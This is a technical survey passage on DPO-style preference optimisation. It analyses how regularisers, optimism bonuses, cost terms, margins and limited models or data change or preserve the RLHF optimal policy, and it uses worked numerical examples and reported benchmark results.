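The case for the supervised term rests on limited data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a cautious version of RLHF in which an adversary chooses the reward model. The adversary wants a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline policy. The developer chooses the policy π that maximises the adversary's minimum over r of

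η E[r(x,y) − r(x,y₀) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

Here y comes from π, y₀ comes from the baseline policy, L is the Bradley-Terry loss, and η sets the strength of the adversary. The adversary cannot lower the reward of a response that the data cover well without fitting the labels worse, but it can lower the reward of a poorly covered response with almost no increase in L. The policy therefore learns to avoid poorly covered responses, which is known in reinforcement learning as pessimism.

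The adversarial problem reduces to a simple loss in three steps. Under certain conditions, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a fixed reward, the best policy then has the usual closed form, and its regularised value is β log Z(x). The first part of the objective becomes η times the average of β log Z(x) − r(x,y₀), which by DPO's own identity equals −β log(π(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)). Dropping the constant leaves

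L_DPO + ηβ E[−log π(y₀|x)].

If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is DPO with a supervised term of weight ηβ. Liu and colleagues call it regularized preference optimization (RPO).

Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. DPO can minimise its loss by giving b no probability and splitting the probability between a and c in any way, including half each. The supervised term breaks the tie by putting all the probability on a. This policy maximises reward, but it differs from the KL-regularised target, which gives a 59 per cent, b 36 per cent and c 5 per cent when the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and β = 1. The supervised term can choose among DPO's optima here without raising the DPO loss because b won no comparisons in the data.

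The theorem bounds how far RPO's expected true reward falls below that of any competing policy that the data cover. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The result assumes that

- annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of rewards considered;
- the comparisons cover the competing policy and the baseline policy, though not every response;
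- the reward class is regular enough for the swap of maximum and minimum.

The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more informative about the rate of improvement than about the error on a real data set.

The theorem sets both η and β proportional to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data, so the weight of the supervised term falls as 1/N. Pessimism is thus a temporary correction for missing data, which agrees with the condition that the coefficient must go to zero. The guarantee concerns reward without the KL penalty and does not establish that the optimum stays the same. A developer who keeps both coefficients fixed has a different objective from the one in the theorem.

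Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tested fixed coefficients of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A coefficient of 0.03 gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate was 26.1 per cent, compared with 24.3 for plain DPO, but the raw win rate was 21.9 per cent for both. The share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred response the higher probability rose only from 55.9 to 56.3 per cent. Because they chose the coefficient on the same benchmark, the 1.8-point gain in length-controlled win rate may be slightly too high.

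These weights have less effect than their values suggest. Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.693. The unweighted supervised loss must therefore have been about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but not as a total for a whole answer. For a 300-token answer, a weight of 0.03 on the per-token average is equivalent to a weight of only 0.0001 on the answer's log-probability. At β = 0.01, DPO's initial gradient with respect to that log-probability is 0.005 in magnitude, or 50 times larger. A developer who sums over tokens instead of averaging would need a far smaller coefficient for the same effect.

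### Optimism in XPO, SELM and VPO

Pessimism suits a fixed data set. In online training, the model can write new responses and get labels for them, so it can learn from responses that the existing data cover poorly. Plain online DPO finds such responses only by chance. In each round, it samples responses from the current policy, collects labels and trains again on all the data.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can fail even with two possible responses. If the reference policy rarely gives the better one, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in 1/β. For up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, there is a constant probability that every policy so far falls at least 1/8 short of the best value of the regularised objective. At β = 0.01, this bound is about 134,000 rounds.

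The standard remedy is optimism: act as if the most favourable reward consistent with the data were true. If it is true, the policy does well, and if it is false, the new labels correct it. To implement this, one can reverse the sign of the pessimistic term. The developer now looks for a reward that fits the labels but gives the best policy a large advantage over typical reference responses. The same algebra turns this into

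L_DPO + α E[log π(y₀|x)],

where y₀ comes from the reference policy and α > 0. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of typical reference responses. It is a supervised term with a negative weight.

A policy's implicit reward for a response approximates r(x,y) − V(x), where V(x) is the value of the prompt under the best policy. Lowering the implicit reward of familiar responses is optimistic because it amounts to assuming a higher V(x), which would require better responses among the unfamiliar ones. The policy then samples unfamiliar responses more often.

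Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, uses this loss with one change to the sampling. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. An annotator compares them, and the program refits the policy to all comparisons so far, adding α log π for each reference response. After T rounds, the program returns the policy with the highest regularised objective, which the developer can estimate on validation data.

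*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) (SELM) derives a similar loss by adding an optimism term to the fitting of the reward model, solving the inner problem for the best policy, and rewriting the reward in terms of that policy. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) (VPO) uses such a term with either sign, pushing the reward estimate towards high-value responses online and against them offline. Its offline version has the same purpose as RPO.

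The optimism term moves the optimum in every round. Its derivative, απ_ref/π, is the same for all responses only when π = π_ref. In the three-response example, with pairs drawn from the reference policy and α = 0.05, the optimal shares change from 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to 0.109, 0.204 and 0.687. When α exceeds about 0.07, the loss has no minimum, because moving all probability to C lowers it without limit. XPO's theory rules this out by assuming a bound on the ratio between any allowed policy and the reference.

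The theory also determines the coefficient α, which for XPO is proportional to β/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. A run with four times as many rounds should therefore use about half the α. The formula also includes the range of rewards and a measure of how many different responses the policy class could favour. Developers rarely know these quantities, so in practice they tune α.

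### Regret and an unchanged optimum

The guarantee for XPO is about progress over the whole run. This is usually measured by cumulative regret. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between the total reward an optimal policy would have obtained and the total the learner obtained. If regret after T rounds is at most 10√T, the average regret per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and at most 0.1 after 10,000. The best policy of the run is at least as good as the average, so a regret bound also shows how many rounds suffice to find a good policy. It doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, or that π* minimises the training loss in any given round.

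Xie and colleagues prove a bound of this type by splitting the shortfall of each policy into two parts. One part is the error of its implicit reward model, which more data reduce. The other is

E[β log π(y₀|x) − β log π*(y₀|x)],

with y₀ again from the reference policy. This part is negative when the policy is optimistic, and the added term keeps it low. The average shortfall over T rounds then shrinks roughly as 1/√T. Unlike the guarantee for RPO, this one includes the KL penalty in the objective.

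A loss can leave the optimal policy unchanged without giving low regret, and vice versa. With unlimited data and full support, the plain DPO loss has π* as its minimiser in every round, yet online DPO can take exponentially long to discover the better response. XPO's loss has a minimiser other than π* in each round, but XPO finds a near-optimal policy sooner. A developer who needs π* itself could use XPO to collect comparisons and then train a final policy on them with α = 0.

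The three methods' guarantees differ in strength. According to Xie and colleagues, SELM has no bound on the amount of data it needs, and VPO's online bound covers only linear reward models and grows exponentially with the KL parameter. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched the performance of versions of DPO without deliberate exploration, with significantly fewer comparisons.

### A bonus that cancels itself

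A small change in the derivation makes the exploration term disappear. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, analyse the simplest optimistic objective for fitting a reward:

L(r) − κ max_π E[r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

One exploration bonus rewards a high value for the best policy, without comparing that value with a baseline. Under KL regularisation, this bonus provably yields the same policies as no bonus. The inner maximum is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref. Substituting the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) for r turns this average into Σ π(y|x) = 1, whose logarithm is zero. The bonus is therefore zero for every policy, and the loss is plain DPO.

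This is because rewards can shift by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to every reward raises the bonus by 5κ without changing the fit or the policy, so the bonus can favor a larger constant instead of exploration. The bonus has an effect only if the objective includes a reference point for the reward. As Li and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, SELM gets one by subtracting the reward of a reference response, which is why its exploration term still has an effect. VPO assumes a distribution under which the average reward is zero, but in practice it substitutes rejected responses, whose average reward may not be zero. XPO has a separate derivation. The proof therefore refutes the general formula but not the losses that these methods use in training.

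With other penalties, the exploration bonus does not vanish, but it has the wrong effect. Under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the definition, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) under the reference policy. This average is highest when π = π_ref, so the bonus keeps the policy at its starting point.

Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if its upward push on a response weakens as past policies sample that response more often. In practice, they use the reference policy to stand in for past policies. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) lets the reward inside the bonus depend on π_ref, which offsets the pull of the penalty. Under the usual KL penalty, GEB adds to the objective the average, over reference responses, of a positive function u that falls as π(y|x) rises. Their choices of u include 2 − π and 1/π. Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the practical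 loss of SELM and XPO, so under this penalty GEB extends those earlier methods more than it corrects them.

They compared the methods over three rounds of online training, with a reward model in place of annotators. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the usual KL penalty, in per cent:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus without a reference point | 78.4 | 73.1 |
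| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, range of three versions | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The second row matches the first exactly, as the proof implies. The earlier exploration methods scored within 1.5 points of DPO, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When Li and colleagues repeated training five times, the win rates of DPO and GEB varied by about one point between runs, so these differences may be noise. GEB beat DPO by 2 to 3 points on Mistral and by 1 to 2 on Llama, where one of the three versions was not significantly better.

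The benefit was larger where exploration should matter most. Li and colleagues selected about 12,000 mathematics problems that the open model Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. Models trained on these problems with GEB solved 62 to 63 per cent of the test problems within 16 attempts, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 57 per cent for DPO. In a simulated choice among 1,000 options, all three versions of GEB found the best option, which the reference policy rarely chose, while DPO settled on an inferior one.

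In the main experiments, GEB applies the bonus only to rejected responses. This restriction raised the best version's win rate on Mistral from 79.8 to 81.0 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that it preserves optimism because rejected responses lie in regions of low probability. But the bonus makes the responses it covers less likely, so if they were already rare, it would discourage exploration there. The restricted term also depends on the preference label and adds to DPO's push against rejected responses. Comparing GEB with an equally strong penalty on rejected responses that lacks the exploratory form would help separate the effect of exploration from that of the extra penalty.

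### Costs that are meant to change the target

In constrained alignment, the added term is supposed to move the optimum. The developer wants the highest regularised reward among policies whose average cost, such as harmfulness, is at most zero on some scale. The usual method subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and maximises

E[r(x,y) − λc(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The optimum is proportional to π* exp(−λc/β), so the term makes responses with a higher cost c less likely. The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier and should be just large enough to satisfy the constraint.

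Suppose C has a cost of 1 and A and B each have a cost of −1. The average cost under π* is 0.058, above the limit of 0. A multiplier of 0.058 reduces C's share from 0.529 to 0.5, which brings the average cost to 0. If π* had already met the limit, the correct multiplier would be 0 and the target would stay the same.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, find this optimum from two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm. They first train a model π_r with plain DPO on the helpfulness data. They then derive a loss for the harm data in which π_r supplies the missing rewards. The reference policy cancels from this loss, which leaves

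−E log σ( (β/λ) log[π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)] − (β/λ) log[π(y_h|x)/π_r(y_h|x)] ),

where y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one. This is ordinary DPO on the safety labels, with π_r as the reference policy and β/λ as the penalty. A larger multiplier weakens the pull towards the helpful model. The method trains two models, whereas the earlier approach of safe RLHF needs three: a reward model, a cost model and the final policy.

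After each round, the full algorithm estimates the policy's average cost and raises λ if the cost is above zero or lowers it if below. With enough data, coverage and rounds, the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the constraint both approach zero. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so, like a regret bound, it concerns the whole run. It also requires that some policy, such as one that refuses harmful requests, satisfies the constraint by some margin.

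An online version avoids the need for good data coverage by subtracting an exploration bonus from the implicit reward inside the DPO comparison. The bonus is large for responses that the data cover poorly, and subtracting it makes those responses more likely, consistent with the algebra for response-level bonuses.

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, Du and colleagues mostly fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which penalizes harm but does not enforce a limit on it. On prompts from TruthfulQA, their models had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores among the methods compared. On a safety test set, the versions with λ of 2 or more beat most of the alternatives but not Beaver-v3, a model trained with safe RLHF. Starting from the λ = 2 model, less than an hour of further training with an adjustable multiplier improved the results significantly. The developers of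 safe RLHF made both the cost model used in that training and the models that scored the answers, so some of the improvement may reflect similarities in how these models rate harm.

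## When the model or the data cannot reach the target

Most of the results so far compare optimal policies over all possible distributions, with unlimited labels for every pair. In practice, a model has a fixed number of parameters, and a data set often has one label per pair. Prompt-only shifts, and potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of 0, still leave the optimal policy unchanged for a limited model. But DPO and RLHF may then have different optimal policies, even without added terms.

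### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses DPO for models that can represent only some policies. Each of these policies has an implicit reward, and the model can express only those rewards. If the model has d parameters, the set of rewards it can express has at most d dimensions, while the space of all rewards has one dimension for each prompt-response pair. The true reward therefore usually lies outside the set, even after a shift that depends only on the prompt.

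DPO then finds the expressible reward that best fits the annotators' choices. The average loss on a pair is the entropy of its labels plus the KL divergence between the true win probability and the one that the policy implies. The entropy does not depend on the policy, so DPO minimises

Σ n(x,y₁,y₂) · KL(true win probability ‖ implied win probability),

where n is the number of times that annotators compared the pair. If the model can express the true reward, every divergence in the sum can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to compromise, and it fits the most frequently compared pairs best.

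RLHF leads to a different compromise, because maximising its objective over a limited class of policies is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence weights each error by how often the policy π produces that response, and the counts n do not appear in it.

### A model with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO moves the policy the wrong way. Responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to 1 for A, e^θ for B and e^(−θ) for C. Raising θ makes B more likely and C less likely, so no value of θ makes both more likely than A.

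Suppose that annotators compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either of them with C. They prefer B to A in 73 per cent of comparisons, and the only way for the model to fit this is to raise θ. That makes C, the best response, less likely. The results at β = 1 are:

| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A–B comparisons | 0.40 | 0.316 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.90 |
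| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0.314 | 0.205 | 0.481 | 1.17 |
| Best available policy for RLHF | −1.00 | 0.245 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 1.42 |

When most comparisons are between A and B, DPO reverses the order of B and C, and the resulting policy has a lower average reward than the reference policy. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not end below the reference policy's average reward, because it can keep that policy without penalty. The direction of DPO's error depends only on how many times annotators compare each pair. DPO moves the policy the wrong way when they compare A with B more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs, and leaves it unchanged at that threshold.

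The failure occurs even though this example has unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, an exact optimiser and full support. Changing β does not prevent it either. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0, βθ and −βθ, up to a shared constant, so changing β rescales DPO's θ to 0.40/β without changing its sign.

Equal counts do not always help. If the reference policy has θ = 2, it gives B 87 per cent of the time and C 2 per cent. DPO with equal counts then lowers B to 80 per cent, but most of the probability B loses goes to A, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A developer would need to know the true reward to choose counts that avoid such results.

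### More rewards become equivalent

With an unrestricted policy class, two rewards lead to the same RLHF policy only if they differ by a prompt-only shift. A limited model has a larger class of equivalent rewards. To describe it, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the RLHF objective near the reference policy. Let g(x,y) be the gradient of log π_ref(y|x) with respect to the parameters, a list of d numbers. The best parameters are then approximately

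θ_ref + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(x,y) g(x,y)],

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from the reference policy. The matrix F, the Fisher information, is the average of g times its own transpose and measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy.

The reward enters this formula only through the average of r·g. Adding δ(x,y) to the reward therefore leaves the solution unchanged exactly when

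E[δ(x,y) g(x,y)] = 0.

These are d linear equations, one per parameter. They require δ to lie in the null space of the matrix whose columns are the gradients g, each weighted by the probability of its prompt and response. A shift that depends only on the prompt always satisfies the equations, because the gradients for each prompt average to zero under the reference policy. Many other functions also satisfy them, because there are far more possible responses than parameters.

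In the example, g is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so the condition is δ(B) = δ(C). A bonus for A alone satisfies this condition. The bonus would change π* if the policy class were unrestricted, but to a first approximation this model cannot respond to it. The bonus does change how often annotators would prefer A, which is why comparisons with A can lead DPO to rank B and C wrongly.

This equivalence holds only near the reference policy. At β = 10, a bonus of 1 for A changes the best θ from −0.053 to −0.051. At β = 1, the same bonus changes the best θ from −1.00 to −0.60.

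### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a learned number δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response. Its loss is

−E log σ(Δ + δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l)), subject to E[δ(x,y) g(x,y)] = 0.

Training adjusts δ along with the policy, and the developer discards δ afterwards. The constraint prevents δ from growing for every preferred response, which could bring the loss close to zero while leaving the policy unchanged. Under the constraint, δ can fit only those reward differences that do not affect the local RLHF solution, and the policy has to fit the rest.

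In the example, a bonus of −1.5 for A and θ = −0.5 at β = 1 fit all three preference probabilities exactly. The implicit rewards plus δ are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which have the correct gaps of 1. Because the fit is exact, the counts no longer matter.

A fixed bonus b inside the DPO comparison makes the policy fit r − b instead of r. AuxDPO makes the policy fit r − δ, but it constrains the auxiliary term δ so that r and r − δ have the same local RLHF solution. Of the two, r − δ is the one the model can express. If the policy class is unrestricted, the constraint permits only shifts that depend only on the prompt. These cancel in the comparison, so AuxDPO becomes plain DPO.

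The proof requires β to be large compared with the rewards, so that the best policy stays close to the reference. It also assumes that the log-probabilities are smooth functions of the parameters. The following values of θ show how the approximation behaves in the example:

| β | DPO, equal counts | AuxDPO | Best available policy for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.043 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
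| 0.1 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −20 |

AuxDPO is within about 5 per cent of the RLHF solution at β = 10 but covers only half the distance to it at β = 1. Developers often run DPO with β of 0.1 or below, where the theorem guarantees little about the size of the change.

The constraint is also hard to impose on a large model. A data set with n pairs has 2n values of δ, but training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model requires those values to satisfy 8 billion equations. Unless the gradients are linearly dependent, the only exact solution on the data is δ = 0, which is plain DPO. Gopalan and colleagues impose the constraint exactly when few parameters are trainable. For larger models, they add a penalty of weight λ on each batch and keep δ away from zero, so δ satisfies the constraint only approximately. The batch average also estimates the right quantity only if the responses come from the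 reference policy, and those in existing preference data sets usually do not.

Even so, AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 of their main comparisons, which covered three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. They trained each model either on part of the benchmark or on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. The gains were largest with UltraFeedback. After that training, AuxDPO improved the 8-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, a set of chosen and rejected answers, by 32 per cent relative to the starting model, compared with 14 per cent for DPO. When that model wrote its own answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, it got 39.3 per cent right with AuxDPO, 27.1 with DPO and 25.4 before training.

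Two further results fit the theory. The advantage over DPO was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, which is where a model's limits should matter most. For a 1-billion-parameter model, weakening the constraint by reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 lowered the improvement on MMLU-Pro from 45.8 to 39.3 per cent, about the same as DPO's 39.6. An unconstrained δ seems to contribute little, although the experiments do not establish that the large models came closer to the RLHF solution.

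### One label per pair

Limited data cause a different problem, even for a model that can represent every policy. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the loss on that pair is −log σ(Δ), which keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimises it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The loss approaches its lowest value only as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever β is.

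One-sided labels are common even when annotators disagree. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer one response, three labels will all agree 52 per cent of the time, and a pair with only one label is always one-sided. In the two-response example from the first section, the target at β = 1 gives B about 40 per cent of the time, but DPO trained on a single label pushes that figure towards 100 per cent if the label favours B and towards zero if it favours A.

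Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the DPO minimisers do not depend on π_ref when each prompt has one labelled pair. Any policy that gives the rejected response zero probability and the chosen response positive probability brings the loss to zero, whatever the reference policy is. The same is true of DPO variants that replace the KL divergence with another divergence from the same family.

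In this situation, a claim that a term inside the comparison preserves the optimum can be true but uninformative. For any fixed margin m, the loss −log σ(Δ − m) also goes to zero as Δ grows, and so does the loss with any fixed bonus. The limiting policies are the same with or without the term, but the term changes how far the policy has moved when training stops.

Fitting a reward model to one-sided labels leads to the same infinite gap. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty can then still keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it lacks this protection. A neural network also shares parameters across prompts, so opposing labels on similar pairs can limit the gap, but this effect depends on the network and the data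 as well as β.

### IPO's bounded reward

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average win rate against responses from a fixed sampling distribution. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect even if annotators never disagree. The loss for a labelled pair is

( log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β) )².

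When every label for a pair favours the same response, the IPO loss is smallest at an implicit reward gap of exactly 1/2, and a larger gap increases it. If the labels go both ways and y₁ wins with probability p, the loss is smallest at a gap of p − 1/2. In the two-response example with a single label for B, IPO leads the policy to produce B 29 per cent of the time, instead of approaching 100 per cent.

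IPO, however, does not recover π*. With unlimited labels, it produces B 24 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for DPO and RLHF. In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When responses are sampled from the reference policy, IPO's optimum at β = 1 is 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, whereas π* is 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. IPO's rewards span a narrower range, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The optimum also depends on the sampling distribution, because the win rates depend on it.

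IPO does not solve the problem of a limited model either. In the one-parameter example with mostly A–B comparisons, it moves θ to 0.10, a smaller step than DPO's but still in the wrong direction.

### The conditional equivalence theorem

Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in the idealised setting under the Bradley-Terry model, and they extend the result to a third objective that rewards the log-odds of winning. Their proposition does not require the reference policy to rank the responses in any particular way.

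The theorem of Yang and colleagues does. As the first section mentioned, it requires π* to rank the preferred response first. In terms of the reference policy, this means that for every pair in the data,

log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) > −(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))/β.

The condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward cannot make up the difference.

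The proof that the condition is necessary starts from a pair that violates it. Shifting a little probability in π* from the rejected response to the preferred one raises the difference in their log-probabilities, say by 2ε. If d is the reward gap, the loss on that pair falls from −log σ(d) to −log σ(d + 2βε), so π* does not minimise the DPO loss.

The calculation is correct for a pair whose labels all favour y_w, but it doesn't depend on the violated condition. The reference policy has already cancelled out, and the loss falls by the same amount when π* ranks the preferred response first. The result follows from the one-sided labels alone. With such labels, π* does not minimise the DPO loss for any pair, including those that satisfy the theorem's condition.

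If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model instead, the argument fails. With a reward gap of 1, raising the implicit gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on labels that favour the usual winner from 0.313 to 0.127. But it raises the loss on the opposing labels from 1.313 to 2.127, and the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665. As in the first section's example, π* remains the minimiser whichever response it ranks first.

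The half of the proof that derives equivalence from the ranking condition does assume that π* fits the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the two halves make different assumptions about the labels. If both halves used the same assumption, the ranking condition would not affect the result, because the methods agree for Bradley-Terry labels and disagree for one-sided labels.

The paper is right that a developer may want the model to rank every preferred response above the rejected one, and that the RLHF target does not guarantee this. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that π* would rank the preferred response lower in 45.5 per cent of pairs. The difference in the reference policy's log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward added only 0.20 on average. Log-probabilities of whole responses depend heavily on length, so many of these violations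 may occur because the preferred response is longer rather than because the reference policy is bad at distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

### Adding a constraint and a margin

Their remedy is constrained preference optimization (CPO). It adds γ times the average of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) to the RLHF objective, where γ is a weight and not a discount factor. At the new optimum, the implicit reward gap equals the true gap plus

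γ (1/π(y_w|x) + 1/π(y_l|x)).

CPO replaces π with π_ref in this expression and subtracts the result as a margin inside the DPO loss. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ makes the optimal policy rank every preferred response first.

The proof assumes that a margin of m raises the implicit gap by exactly m. With two-sided labels, the gap rises by less (see the section on margins), so the stated γ can be too small. With one-sided labels, the gap grows without limit even when γ = 0, so plain DPO would also eventually rank the preferred response first.

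In practice, the margin affects training by keeping the weight on a pair in DPO's gradient high for longer. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability is 46.69 higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, a difference of one standard deviation in their data. At β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap must reach 4.7 before the policy ranks the preferred response first. Without a margin, the weight on the pair has by then fallen to about 2 per cent of its initial value.

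The experiments fit this explanation. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6 per cent of comparisons, SimPO 30.0 and DPO 28.9. Yang and colleagues then created poor reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data. After preference training on the remaining pairs, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was between 15 and 17 per cent, and CPO's was between 24 and 28. In these runs, DPO left many more pairs where the policy had improved on the reference but still favoured the rejected response. A method that moves further from a deliberately bad reference policy should produce better answers, so these results support changing the target rather than preserving it.

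A second version, E-CPOC, requires the log-probability of the preferred response to exceed that of the rejected response by at least γ for each pair. Its margin is a smoothed form of β times the amount by which the reference policy falls short of γ. When the reference policy falls far short, this margin cancels it from the loss and leaves approximately −log σ(β(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − γ)), so these pairs no longer keep the model close to the reference policy. The paper reports no experiments with this version.

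### The same constraint on two objectives

Developers usually keep DPO from driving probabilities to zero by stopping early, limiting the learning rate or penalising large weights. Hu and colleagues observe that each of these methods restricts the policies that training can reach, while the derivation of DPO assumes no restriction. They prove that the best policy under the RLHF objective and the best policy under the DPO loss can differ when both must come from the same restricted set.

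They tested this with three responses and known preferences, adding the same penalty, modelled on weight decay, to both objectives. With the penalty's coefficient at zero, the two methods reached almost the same policy. As the coefficient increased, the policies moved considerably further apart. Two objectives with the same optimum can therefore have different optima after a developer adds the same term to both, because they penalise departures from π* differently. A proof that a term is harmless in RLHF does not show that it is harmless in DPO, even though the two methods start with the same target.

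Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, respond by dropping the derivation from RLHF. One of their losses, in the family they call EXPO, is

E log(1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x)) + λ KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The first part fits the policy's own probabilities to the preferences, so its target is proportional to exp(r) and does not involve π_ref. If the reference policy already equals that target, EXPO does not change it, but DPO would. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, DPO would raise C's probability from 0.665 to 0.867. That is correct for the RLHF objective, so the two methods have different targets.

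An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with another EXPO loss had a length-controlled win rate of 20.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7 per cent for DPO, though both had a raw win rate of 14.6 per cent. Hu, Kong and colleagues say that constraints are not a problem for EXPO because it never relied on a link to RLHF. This keeps the derivation valid, but a model with too few parameters can still miss EXPO's target.

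### A penalty on in-sample responses only

The DPO loss does not even identify the objective behind it. The paper that introduced a variant called C2-DPO observes that the same loss follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only in-sample responses, meaning those in the data set. For one prompt, such an objective can take the form

Σ π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ],

where the sum runs over the in-sample responses alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives each of them an implicit reward of r plus a constant. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, and the Bradley-Terry model then yields the ordinary DPO loss.

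However, the optimal policies differ. In the running example, let β = 1 and suppose only A and B are in the sample. The in-sample objective gives A a probability of 0.184 and B 0.300. The remaining 0.516 goes to C, which had a probability of 0.2 under the reference policy. If the missing response had been a bad one instead of the best one, it would have gained the same probability. RLHF's penalty limits such a shift because it applies to every response the policy might generate.

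Under this objective, even a prompt-only shift changes the optimal policy. The policy now controls how much probability falls on the in-sample responses, so subtracting 1 from both of their rewards lowers their total probability. A's probability falls to 0.068 and B's to 0.110, while C's rises to 0.822. B remains 1.63 times as likely as A, so the DPO loss, which depends only on that ratio, does not change.
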